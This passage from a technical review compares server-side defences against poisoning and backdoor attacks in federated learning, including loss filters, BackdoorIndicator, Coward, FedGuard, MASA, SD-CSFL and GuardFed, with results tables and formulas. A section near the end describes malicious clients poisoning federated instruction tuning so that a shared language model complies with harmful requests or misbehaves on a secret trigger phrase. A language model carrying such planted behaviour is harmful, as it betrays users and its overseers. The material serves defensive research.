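| | 30% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| | 60% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 0% | 73.8% | 71.7% | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| | 30% | 66.1% | 56.6% | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| | 60% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 52.9% |

With 60% malicious clients, neither the filter nor server training works alone. The filter alone leaves EMNIST accuracy at 2.2%, equal to random guessing among 45 classes, but adding server training raises it to 77.3%. On CIFAR-10, the best result is 53.6%, at a weight of 0.05. The best result drops to 44.6% when client data are more uneven (α = 0.1).

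The filter hurts performance when there are few attackers or none. It always discards half of the updates, so with no attack it discards honest ones, and the full method loses 1.5 points on EMNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. With 30% malicious clients, filtering without server training is worse than not filtering. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing mainly useful updates, since the geometric median can already cope with 30% malicious clients.

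The angle filter did much worse. With 60% malicious clients, its accuracy never exceeded 53% on EMNIST, and in some settings it stopped training. The server's steps moved the model to a low point of the server's own loss, where honest clients' updates all pointed the wrong way by the server's measure, so the filter rejected them all and the model stopped changing. On EMNIST with α = 0.3 and a weight of 1, this reduced accuracy to 61.1% with no attackers, compared with 85.5% without the filter. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy fell to 35.6%. The loss filter cannot get stuck this way because it always accepts half of the updates.

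Mai and colleagues consider the weight easy to tune, since values from 0.05 to 1 seemed to work. But 0.05 worked badly in at least one case, EMNIST with α = 0.3 and 60% malicious clients, where the loss filter reached only 20.7% accuracy, compared with 74.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 79.9% at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, however, 0.05 was best and accuracy fell as the weight rose. A real server would have to choose a weight without a test set that matches the clients' data. The worry about giving the server's data too much influence is justified, but only at high weights. With no filter and no attack, raising the weight from 0 to 2 lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and by almost nothing on EMNIST.

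The attacks were also fairly crude, since no attacker shaped its updates to pass the filter or tried to plant a backdoor. The experiments did not include a direct comparison with FLTrust. The closest comparison with another defence was a version that removed server training and replaced the geometric median with a plain average, which makes the loss filter resemble Zeno++. That version scored only 11% or 12% on CIFAR-10 with 30% malicious clients. Zeno++ itself might have done better, because it would have shrunk the reversed updates that attackers had multiplied by ten.

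### When a mismatch is small enough

To explain why such different data can help, Mai and colleagues say that the mismatch has to be small in relation to the differences among the clients. The condition comes from the 2022 paper, which defines both quantities by gradients. Let $F$ be the average loss over all $N$ clients and $f_k$ the loss of client $k$. Then $G^2$ limits how far the clients differ from their average, and $\xi^2$ limits how far the server differs from it:

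$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\nabla f_k(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2 \le G^2, \qquad \|\nabla f_0(w)-\nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \xi^2$$

The server's data are useful when $\xi^2$ is much smaller than $G^2$.

Suppose two clients have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose average is (1, 0). Each client's squared distance from the average is 9. If the server's gradient is (1, 1), its squared distance is only 1. The server's direction is 45 degrees off, which is poor, but each client's is about 72 degrees off. In a round where the server samples only one of the two clients, a step on the server's own data would bring the overall update closer to the average direction.

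The usefulness of such a step also changes during training. A server step with learning rate $\eta$ is sure to lower the clients' loss if

$$\|\nabla F\|^2 + (1-L\eta)\,\|\nabla f_0\|^2 > \|\nabla F-\nabla f_0\|^2$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradients can change. Early in training both gradients are large and the condition is easy to meet. Near the clients' optimum $\nabla F$ is almost zero, the two sides are nearly equal apart from the $L\eta$ term, and a server step can push the model away from the optimum. The convergence bound in the 2022 paper has the same pattern. With suitable learning rates, a server weight of $\gamma$ divides the main term due to client differences by $1+\gamma$, but it also adds an error of up to

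$$\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\xi^2$$

to the squared gradient of the clients' loss. The term due to client differences fades as training goes on, whereas the added error does not. It is about $0.09\,\xi^2$ at a weight of 0.1 and $0.5\,\xi^2$ at a weight of 1, which is a reason to keep the weight low when the data match badly.

In their 2022 experiments, Mai and colleagues also measured how a mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data affects training when all clients are honest. Each client held CIFAR-10 images from only two classes, and the server trained either on images from a few of the clients or on STL-10 photographs. With 250 client images, the global model passed 50% accuracy after 238 rounds and ended at 58.5%. With 720 STL-10 photographs, it needed 333 rounds and ended at 58.4%. Each photograph was therefore only about a third as useful as a matching image. The photographs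 still helped, because a leading method for uneven client data that uses no server data took 502 rounds to pass 50% and ended at 57.8%.

The argument has less support when some clients are malicious. Mai and colleagues treat malicious updates as an extreme case of unusual client data, and expect the condition to hold when there are attackers. But attackers make the updates more spread out, which satisfies the condition without making the server's data any more useful for telling honest clients from malicious ones. The 2026 paper leaves proofs about its algorithm to future work. A server also could not check the condition without the clients' data.

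The two server datasets are also closer to the clients' data than they look. The typed characters cover all 45 classes, and the STL-10 images cover nine of the ten classes and are photographs, like the clients' images. The experiments therefore support using data that differ in appearance but share the clients' classes. They provide little evidence about missing classes, because Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and a model that never recognised frogs, the missing class, could still score 54%.

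### Planting the server's data in the global model

A server can also create the overlap by adding its own data to the training. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) does this with out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike anything in the clients' task. For example, if the clients are classifying photographs, the server can use handwritten characters.

Before sending out the global model, the server trains it to give these images labels chosen at random from the clients' classes. Clients then train the model, and ordinary training tends to erase the planted labels. But a client that plants a backdoor trains the model to assign unusual inputs (those with the trigger) to one class, which tends to preserve the planted labels for that class. The server then tests each returned model on the planted images. If a model still gives the planted label to more than, say, 95% of the images for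 some class, the server rejects the model and takes that class to be the backdoor's target.

With this defence, clients only have to train as normal, and the server needs no clean examples of the task. Like most defences that use server data, it cannot run under secure aggregation. Li and Dai report that it consistently outperformed earlier defences. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Coward* that it catches most attackers, but found that it also rejects many honest clients. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3 and one attacker among the ten clients in each round, it caught 93% of malicious updates and rejected 31% of honest ones, while MultiKrum caught 57.5% and rejected 38.1%.

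The false alarms arise because neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence, even when nobody has planted labels. A benign model that happens to be biased towards one class can therefore look as if it has kept the planted labels. Li and colleagues found that random planting makes this tendency stronger and less stable from round to round.

Their own method, Coward, reverses the test by rejecting models that have lost a backdoor planted by the server. This backdoor is a watermark that makes a model assign out-of-distribution images with a certain trigger to one fixed class. A malicious client that adds a backdoor with a different target overwrites the watermark. Honest models mostly keep it, and a bias in how they classify out-of-distribution images is less likely to count against them. The server also gives the untriggered images fixed labels instead of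 random ones.

Li and colleagues then varied the planted data. Both methods caught at least 95% of malicious updates in every case, but the share of honest updates they wrongly rejected differed greatly:

| Clients' task | Planted data | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 57.4% | 12.7% |
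| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | EMNIST | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 2.2% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 1.5% |
| EMNIST | Random noise | 73.5% | 4.8% |

BackdoorIndicator performs worst with random noise on every task, so even a defence designed for unrelated data benefits from some resemblance to the clients' data. Closer resemblance doesn't always help, though. For CIFAR-100, handwritten characters worked better than the much more similar CIFAR-10 photographs. The false alarms did little damage to the global model, whose main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.7% with the best planted data and 90.7% with noise. They may matter more to the clients whose data the server keeps leaving out.

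These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and Coward also has a weakness. Backdoors with the same target class reinforce each other, so an attacker who targets the watermark's class may leave the watermark intact. Li and colleagues tested a related strategy, in which the attacker makes a new guess at the watermark's class each round and plants a similar mark. The detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the attacker's two marks interfered with each other, so the backdoor worked on only 22.9% of triggered inputs.

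### Sending the server's data to the clients

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has every client train on images that the server supplies. The method relies on membership inference, which uses a model's confidence on an example to infer whether the model was trained on it. If a client has trained properly, its model should be confident on the server's images. An attack that corrupts the model should reduce that confidence.

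The server copies a tiny clean seed set 100 times, so that models trained on it become very confident about it. It then trains 100 practice models on these copies, some honestly and others with known attacks, and sets aside one honest model as a reference. For each practice model, it calculates how much the output probabilities differ from the reference model's, over all classes and for the correct class alone. It uses these two numbers alone to train a simple classifier to separate honest models from malicious ones. When federated training starts, each client receives the seed set, makes its own 100 copies and adds them to its local data. The server calculates the same two numbers for every model the clients return and discards those that the classifier labels malicious.

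Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with 30 clients, 90% of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack running at once. The clients' data were extremely uneven (α = 0.01). FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, 84.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 87.3% on a 43-class set of road signs. Plain averaging with no attackers reached 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2%. FLTrust reached only 27.4%, 46.6% and 0.3%.

The comparison is unfair to FLTrust because it was given only as many images as the seed set, which was 0.01% of each dataset. That is about seven images for MNIST, far fewer than the 100 FLTrust's developers used. The screening method from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* removes the clients that raise the server's loss. It scored 86.7% on road signs, within a point of FedGuard, but it was given the number of malicious clients and failed completely on the other two datasets.

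About five seed images were enough for FedGuard with 43 kinds of road sign, so most classes cannot have appeared in the seed set. FLTrust needs data that produce model updates pointing in roughly the same direction as the clients' updates, whereas FedGuard only has to check whether a client has learned the images it was sent. In principle those images could come from anywhere, and Jiang and colleagues suggest open datasets as one source. In their experiments, though, the seed images came from the same dataset as the clients' data, so the results do not show how well FedGuard works with images from elsewhere.

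This creates extra work for clients. With MNIST's 60,000 training images divided among 30 clients, each has about 2,000, and 700 copies of the seed images add about a third to its training. Mai and colleagues objected in 2022 to sharing server data with clients because of this burden. They also showed that sharing has the same effect on the overall training objective as giving the server's data a weight of $Nn_0/n$, where $N$ is the number of clients, $n_0$ the number of shared examples and $n$ the total number of client examples. For FedGuard on MNIST, the weight is 30 × 700 / 60,000 = 0.35, which is large for only seven images.

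FedGuard also depends on clients' cooperation in a way that BackdoorIndicator does not. An honest client that skips training on the extra images, perhaps because its battery is low, may look malicious. A malicious client also receives the images, and could train on them faithfully while adding a backdoor that affects only triggered inputs. FedGuard did reject every backdoored model in one small test with eight clients, but those clients had altered half of their local data and did not try to imitate the reference model's confidence.

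## The case for generating the data with a pre-trained model

A server that can neither collect matching examples nor borrow related ones can generate examples with a pre-trained model. No patient or customer has to share data, and the server can choose how many examples of each class to generate. Researchers have tested two defences against malicious clients with generated images, and both worked almost as well as they did with real images. But the generator in the first test was probably trained on the same dataset as the clients. The second defence uses a filtering rule that cannot reliably remove attackers when they are the majority.

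### How MASA tests a client's model

MASA is the defence by Xu and colleagues that runs training in reverse on each client's model. The server starts by rebuilding each client's model from its update, blending in some of the average update $\bar\Delta$:

$$\tilde w_k = w_t + \lambda\,\Delta_k + (1-\lambda)\,\bar\Delta$$

The weight $\lambda$ should be above 0.5 so that the client's own update dominates, and Xu and colleagues settled on 0.7. Without blending, honest models would react differently to the test because their training data differ. A model trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, for example, has learned little about trucks and so has little about them to unlearn. Blending in the average update gives every model some knowledge of every class.

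The server then takes each blended model through five passes over the proxy dataset. For each batch $x$ of images, it changes the parameters in the direction that raises the loss $L$:

$$\tilde w_k \leftarrow \tilde w_k + \eta_u\,\nabla L(\tilde w_k; x)$$

It adds up the losses along the way, which gives a total $A_k$ for each client. Finally, it measures how far each total lies above the median, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the totals:

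$$c_k = \frac{A_k - \mathrm{median}(A)}{\sigma}$$

Clients that score below 1 pass, and the server averages their original updates.

Suppose five clients have totals of 10, 11, 12, 40 and 42, and the last two are malicious. The median is 12 and the standard deviation is about 14.7, so the malicious clients score 1.9 and 2.0 and fail, while the honest ones score zero or less. Using the mean instead of the median would lower the malicious clients' scores to 1.2 and 1.3, because their large totals pull the mean up to 23. If three clients are malicious and the totals are 10, 11, 40, 41 and 42, the median is 40 and every client passes. MASA therefore needs an honest majority, which Xu and colleagues assume.

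Their explanation of why backdoored models lose the main task faster than honest ones is partly intuition. The idea is that the backdoor's parameters are mostly inactive on clean images, so raising the loss on those images mainly changes the parameters that serve the main task. In a test with six clients, two of them malicious, the malicious models' loss rose well above the honest models' on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the models within each group behaved alike. Xu and colleagues do not prove that this must happen, and they assume that the attacker does not know which defence the server uses.

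The proxy images must overlap with the clients' data because the test measures how fast a model's loss rises as the server makes it unlearn those images. If the clients' models classify animals and vehicles and the server uses handwritten digits, the models have nothing to unlearn. Their loss on the digits is high from the start, and how fast it rises has no clear connection to whether they contain a backdoor.

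MASA works well with real proxy images from the clients' own dataset. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven clients (α = 0.1), it kept robustness accuracy at 50.0% under the simple backdoor attack that left MultiKrum with 0.42%. But its performance depends heavily on the threshold. On unevenly split CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks, MASA let through 6.8% of malicious updates with a threshold of 1, 71.7% with 1.5 and 95.3% with 2. Turning off the blending raised the 6.8% to 12.5%. Xu and colleagues could see which setting worked best because they knew which clients were malicious, information that a real server wouldn't have.

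### The test with generated images

Xu and colleagues then replaced the 500 real proxy images for CIFAR-10 with 500 images from StyleGAN-XL, 50 per class. Four of the 20 clients were malicious. In the BadNets attack, these clients stamped a trigger on half of their training images and changed the labels of those images to one the attacker chose. In the scaling attack, they also doubled their updates. The uneven split used α = 0.5.

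| Clients' data | Attack | Proxy images | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate | Robustness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Either | Generated | 90.88% | 0.71% | 88.96% |
| | | Real | 90.86% | 0.87% | 88.91% |
| Uneven | BadNets | Generated | 88.52% | 1.47% | 84.31% |
| | | Real | 88.44% | 0.77% | 85.21% |
| Uneven | Scaling | Generated | 88.48% | 0.80% | 85.57% |
| | | Real | 88.60% | 0.96% | 85.34% |

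With evenly split data, the results for the two attacks match to two decimal places, probably because MASA removed every malicious update in both. With uneven data, BadNets succeeded about twice as often when the proxy images were generated, but the scaling attack succeeded slightly less often. These differences are too small to matter, since even the ideal filter in another of Xu and colleagues' experiments left an attack success rate of 1.43%.

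The generator's training data matters more, but Xu and colleagues say only that they used a StyleGAN-XL checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a trained model. The Hugging Face model page *StyleGAN-XL* links to seven checkpoints. Four were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the others on CIFAR-10, human faces and Pokémon. Only the CIFAR-10 checkpoint produces CIFAR-10's ten classes directly, so it is very probably the one they used.

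If so, the generator had learned from CIFAR-10, the dataset that Xu and colleagues divided among the clients. The generated images then matched the clients' data in classes, proportions and appearance for the same reason that the real proxy images did, so the two sets could be expected to perform alike. The test shows that MASA tolerates the small flaws of generated images, but not that a server without access to data like the clients' could produce a matching set, because such a server would have no generator trained on that data.

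MASA could have been tested more fairly with one of the ImageNet checkpoints, which makes images 32 pixels wide, the same size as CIFAR-10's. The server would have had to pick ImageNet classes to stand for "truck" or "frog" and accept some difference in appearance, as a real server would. Comparing the two generators would also have shown how much MASA's result depended on a generator trained on the benchmark.

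### Whether generated images vary enough

A generator can make convincing images that are too much alike. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, measured variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. On ImageNet at 128 pixels, recall was 0.35 for BigGAN, an older GAN, 0.55 for StyleGAN-XL, and 0.65 for ADM, a diffusion model. Steering ADM more firmly towards the requested class improved its score on a standard measure of realism but cut recall to 0.59. If a server steers its generator so that each image fits its label, the images may therefore be less varied.

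An early version of StyleGAN-XL produced images so similar within each class that its recall was 0.004. Yet its inception score, which mainly rewards images that a classifier can recognise with confidence, was 57.6. Sauer and colleagues raised recall to 0.15 by giving the generator descriptions of the classes taken from an existing image classifier, but the inception score fell to 35.8. A server that chose between the two generators by inception score would have picked the early version, which is worse because its images are less varied.

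For a defence, a lack of variety is much like a shortage of data. Fifty nearly identical truck images give the server little more information than one, and MASA stopped working on clients with uneven data when Xu and colleagues cut the number of real proxy images far enough. Low variety can also hurt honest clients, because a client whose truck images look unlike all the generated ones may seem abnormal.

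The one advantage of GANs is speed. On the same graphics processor, StyleGAN-XL took 0.05 seconds to make a 128-pixel image and ADM took 27 seconds. At those rates, 500 images take 25 seconds with StyleGAN-XL and nearly four hours with ADM. The server needs to generate its proxy dataset only once, so the extra variety is worth the four hours.

### Stylised images and an entropy score

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion largely avoid the objection about the benchmark, because their developers trained them on general collections of web images. *SD-CSFL*, a 2026 conference paper by Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, uses Stable Diffusion 2 to build a proxy dataset for a defence that also covers untargeted attacks.

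Alharbi and colleagues first had ChatGPT-3.5 list features of each class, such as the feather colours and surroundings of a bird species. They then combined these at random into prompts, for example a green parrot on a branch in a forest. They also describe asking for deliberately unrealistic images, with exaggerated artistic effects and bold brushstrokes. They argue that such images make malicious models give more erratic predictions while honest models stay stable. In their appendix, however, they call the images photorealistic, so it is unclear how stylised the images were.

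This produced 14,523 images for CIFAR-10 (about 1,450 per class) and 20,475 for a dataset of 525 bird species (39 per species). When scoring models, the server samples images from rarer classes more often, so that all classes count about equally.

SD-CSFL scores each client's model by how uncertain it is about these images. If the model gives an image the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the $K$ classes, its entropy is

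$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ln p_j$$

The entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and $\ln K$ when it gives all $K$ classes equal probability, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. A model that gives 90% to one class and divides the rest equally among the other nine has an entropy of about 0.54. The client's score is the average entropy over the generated images.

SD-CSFL computes its score without comparing predictions with the correct labels, so a generated "truck" that looks more like a car does little harm. In MASA, the same image would add noise to the loss. SD-CSFL therefore suits generated data, whose labels are not fully reliable. However, a model that is confidently wrong gets the same score as one that is confidently right.

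The link between backdoors and entropy is less certain. Alharbi and colleagues argue that an attacker's two goals conflict, which makes the model's predictions on clean images less certain. Xu and colleagues start from nearly the opposite observation, that the backdoor has almost no effect on how a model handles clean images. Both could be right if stylised images reveal uncertainty that ordinary photographs do not. But Alharbi and colleagues did not compare stylised images with plain generated ones, so the benefit of stylising them is untested.

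They tested SD-CSFL against two untargeted and three backdoor attacks, using 30 clients, of whom 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. With moderately uneven data (α = 0.9), they report higher accuracy and much lower backdoor success than with rival defences on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset. They report improvements of up to 35% in detecting untargeted attacks and 80% in reducing backdoor success. The bird comparison left out several rivals that were unstable even without an attack.

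On CIFAR-10, Alharbi and colleagues also ran the defence with real images held out from the clients' dataset. The real images did slightly better, which they attribute to a closer match with the clients' data. They show the gap only as curves, without numbers. They did not make this comparison on the bird images, where generating the right details is harder.

The gap is small given how much the generated images differed from the real ones. Alharbi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the generated images and CIFAR-10 to show that the generated images did not leak private data. It was 0.003, compared with 0.57 between CIFAR-10 and a sample of itself. This suggests that the images used in an entropy test may not need to look much like the clients' data. The result is better evidence for generated proxy data than MASA's test, because the generator was general-purpose. The weakness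 of this evidence is the rule that turns the scores into decisions.

### Whether a percentile rule can remove a majority

SD-CSFL has no fixed limit for a suspicious score. In each round, the server ranks the clients by entropy and keeps those in the middle. A setting $\delta$ determines the size of the band:

$$\text{keep client } k \text{ if } \; Q_{\delta/2} \le s_k \le Q_{1-\delta/2}$$

where $s_k$ is the client's score and $Q_p$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of all the clients' scores fall. Alharbi and colleagues used $\delta = 0.60$ throughout, which keeps the scores between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The server therefore rejects about 60% of clients in every round, even when none are malicious. With 30 clients, it drops the nine lowest and the nine highest scores and keeps 12.

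Whether those 12 are honest depends on where the attackers' scores fall:

| Malicious clients | Where they score | Honest clients kept | Malicious clients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 (20%) | All above the honest clients | 12 | 0 |
| 12 of 30 (40%) | All above the honest clients | 9 | 3 |
| 18 of 30 (60%) | All above the honest clients | 3 | 9 |
| 18 of 30 (60%) | Half above, half below | 12 | 0 |
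| 18 of 30 (60%) | All in the middle | 0 | 12 |

The rule can remove all 18 attackers only if half of them score higher than every honest client and half score lower. Alharbi and colleagues say that backdoored models and one of the two untargeted attacks tend to produce high scores. If all 18 attackers score high, three-quarters of the clients the server keeps are malicious, up from 60% at the start.

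The published detection rates do not fit the rule either. With 40% malicious clients, α = 0.9 and the band from 30% to 70%, Alharbi and colleagues report that SD-CSFL rejected every malicious client and 17% of honest ones. That makes about 15 rejections among 30 clients, but the band has to reject 18, so it should have rejected 33% of the honest clients. The rates for their two other settings also don't add up to the required totals. They may have applied the rule differently from how they describe it, or averaged the rates in some other way.

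The results are closer to the arithmetic prediction when the clients' data is more uneven. At α = 0.5, the backdoor attack A3FL, which adapts its trigger to the global model, succeeded less than 20% of the time when 20% of clients were malicious. Its success rate rose to about 40% with 40% malicious clients and about 60% with 60%.

Alharbi and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee that the server will reject no more than a fraction $\delta$ of honest clients. Their setting allows it to reject up to 60% of them. That limit can fail during an attack because the server calculates the percentiles from all clients, including malicious ones. In the last row of the table, the server rejects every honest client.

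Rejection also affects the next round, because the server sends rejected clients either no new global model or a slightly distorted copy. Honest clients that get no new model keep training from an old one, which may make their next update look unusual too.

MASA has a similar problem, since it measures each client against the median client. In both defences the server uses clean data to compute the scores but identifies suspicious clients by comparing their scores with one another, so a better generator would not remove the need for an honest majority. FLTrust avoids that need by comparing each update with the server's own, and FedGuard by learning its cut-off from practice models that the server trained.

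### Generated images against borrowed ones

A server that can generate images can often also download real ones from a related dataset. *DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) reports results for both kinds of data, but its goal is a global model that still works on images corrupted by noise, blur or bad weather, and it assumes that all clients are honest.

Every so often, the server copies the global model and trains the copy, called the student, on unlabelled images. One part of the loss keeps the student's predictions close to those of the original model, called the teacher. The other part encourages similar predictions for an image and two distorted versions of it. The student then becomes the new global model.

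In the main experiments, the clients had CIFAR-10 images and the server had CIFAR-100 images, which are real photographs of other classes. In a smaller test, the server used images generated by BigGAN. The table shows accuracy without and with the extra training.

| Server's images | Clients' split | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | α = 100 | 90.3% → 89.2% | 70.5% → 77.4% |
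| CIFAR-100 | α = 10 | 89.5% → 88.3% | 69.6% → 75.8% |
| BigGAN | α = 100 | 89.8% → 86.4% | 70.8% → 73.7% |
| BigGAN | α = 10 | 89.5% → 86.3% | 70.1% → 74.9% |

The generated images helped less than the borrowed CIFAR-100 images. They raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.9 and 4.8 points, compared with 6.9 and 6.2 for CIFAR-100, and lowered accuracy on clean images about three times as much as CIFAR-100 did. Bekdache and Shanbhag do not say what data BigGAN was trained on, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, though the low variety of BigGAN's images may be part of it.

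They also derive a bound on how much accuracy the student can lose on clean images:

$$R_{\text{student}} \le R_{\text{teacher}} + \theta(\gamma) + \frac{2}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}} + \frac{1}{2}\,d$$

$R$ is the error rate on the clients' data. $\theta(\gamma)$ is the share of the server's images on which the teacher's top two class probabilities differ by $\gamma$ or less. $D$ measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's on the server's images. The last term, $d$, measures how much the disagreement between two models can differ between the server's images and the clients', and is zero if the two sets come from the same distribution. The bound is loose, since with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $D = 0.001$ the third term alone allows a loss of 9 percentage points. It still shows two ways poor generated images can do damage. The teacher's top two probabilities may be close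 on them, and the student may agree with the teacher on them but not on real images. The server can check for the first problem but not the second, because it has no client data.

DART uses the generated images to change the global model, whereas MASA and SD-CSFL use them only to decide which updates to accept. Flaws in the images can therefore do more harm in DART, which may explain why real images have a clearer advantage there. DART also does not defend against malicious clients. It trains the student to copy the teacher, so if attackers have already damaged the global model, the student will tend to inherit the damage.

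### Specialised fields

All the comparisons above between generated and real images use CIFAR-10, whose classes are everyday things such as trucks, frogs and ships. The training data of any general image generator includes thousands of images of these things. Servers most need generated data in fields such as medicine, where real examples are hardest to obtain, but there is much less evidence for those fields.

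The bird experiment comes closest. Many of the 525 species look alike, and a generated image with the wrong beak or wing markings shows a different species. SD-CSFL did well in this experiment, but its score ignores the label, so the result does not show that the images depicted the right species. MASA or a loss test would depend much more on whether they did.

Medical images raise the same problem, and the server cannot easily check for it. None of the linked StyleGAN-XL checkpoints covers medical images. A server could ask a text-to-image model for a slide of cancerous colon tissue, but it would need a pathologist to tell whether the picture shows the disease or only has the right colours. The server would then be paying for the same expert labour that makes a real dataset expensive. A server with enough suitable public medical images to train its own generator could also use them directly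 as its proxy dataset.

MASA, SD-CSFL and DART include no tests on medical data. The case for using generated proxy data in a hospital network therefore depends on results from CIFAR-10 and bird images.

### Generated safety data for language models

Text may be easier to generate than specialised images. In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions, using their own examples of requests and answers. A malicious client can teach the shared model to comply with harmful requests by training on examples in which the answer complies.

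In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Ye, Chai and colleagues found that this attack reduced the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely by as much as 70 percentage points, and that existing defences recovered at most 4. In their own defence, the server automatically generates examples of safe behaviour after federated training ends and fine-tunes the model on them, without trying to identify the malicious clients. This recovered up to 69 points.

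Here the server trains the model directly on its own data, as in the server training of Mai and colleagues. This is less risky than it is with images, because what counts as a safe answer to a harmful request doesn't depend on the clients' data. A hospital's server and a bank's server could use much the same examples. The generated data therefore don't have to match the clients' data in the way that proxy images do.

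The repair covers only the behaviour that the server's operator thinks to generate examples for. General safety examples may not correct a model that an attacker has taught to give bad financial advice, or to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. Because the server repairs the model only at the end of training, malicious clients can influence it until then.

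## The case for building a generator inside the federation

A pre-trained generator's training data may include nothing like a bank's customer records or a hospital's scans. A server could instead build a generator for the task by fitting one to a few real records, using the global model to train one, or assembling one from material that the clients send. The generated data should then match the clients' data more closely. But the global model, like the material, comes from the clients, and some of them may be malicious.

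### Expanding a few real records

The idea of a server-built generator dates from at least 2019, when Zhao, Chen and colleagues proposed in *PDGAN* that the server train a GAN to reconstruct data like the clients' from their model updates. The server tests each client's model on the reconstructed data and, for that round, drops any client whose accuracy falls below a preset threshold. Zhao, Chen and colleagues reported that this stopped poisoning on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and published a longer version as *Detecting and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022). According to Zafar and colleagues, the GAN still needs some outside data for training, so a server with no data could not start. A survey, *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), adds that the server has to keep retraining such GANs because the data distribution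 drifts over the rounds.

*GuardFed* applies the same idea to tables of personal records. The server starts with a small clean sample, the seed, and expands it with a Gaussian copula, a model that describes each column separately from the way the columns vary together. For a value $x_j$ in column $j$, the server finds the share of seed records at or below it, $F_j(x_j)$, and converts that share into the matching point on a standard normal curve:

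$$z_j = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_j(x_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It then computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the converted columns. To generate a record, it draws a new set of $z$ values with that covariance and reverses the conversion:

$$\tilde z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma), \qquad \tilde x_j = F_j^{-1}\big(\Phi(\tilde z_j)\big)$$

Suppose the seed has four people and two columns. This example divides each rank by five instead of four to keep the highest value from converting to infinity.

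| Age | Income | Age share | Income share | Age $z$ | Income $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| 35 | 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 90,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The two $z$ columns have a correlation of 0.83. The server draws a pair of normal values with that correlation, say 0.5 and 0.1, which correspond to shares of 0.69 and 0.54. It then interpolates between the seed values to get an age of 52 and an income of 47,000. No such person is in the seed, but the record is plausible.

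The server can generate a million such people, but none will be older than 60 or earn more than 90,000. A larger generated table also won't improve the estimate of how age and income are related. With only four people, an observed correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to nearly 1. Ten thousand generated records will show almost exactly 0.83, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

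This holds for any generator fitted only to the seed, because the generated records depend on the seed and on random numbers that have nothing to do with the clients. If $P$ is the clients' true distribution, $D$ the seed and $\tilde D$ the generated data, then

$$I(P;\tilde D) \le I(P;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. What the fitted model does add is an assumption about shape. If the assumption is right, it can smooth out accidents of the sample. If it is wrong, it can destroy real patterns. A Gaussian copula records only how pairs of columns rise and fall together, so if income climbs until 50 and then drops, the correlation may be near zero and the generated table will show no relationship at all.

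### What the expanded sample does in GuardFed

GuardFed defends against attackers who try to make the model unfair as well as inaccurate. They flip a sensitive attribute such as gender in their training data, distort their updates, or do both. The server trains a reference model on the expanded sample, weighting the records so that the sensitive attribute and the label are statistically independent. It takes the cosine $c_k$ between each client's update and the reference update, as in FLTrust. It also measures a fairness gap $q_k$ on the generated records: among people whose correct label is positive, the difference between two groups in the share that the client's model gets right. The trust score is

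$$\max(0, c_k)\, e^{-\tau q_k}$$

With $\tau = 5$, a gap of 0.04 lowers the score by 18%, and a gap of 0.4 lowers it by 86%. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold. It doesn't rescale them first, although removing rescaling from FLTrust made FLTrust vulnerable to attackers who enlarged their updates.

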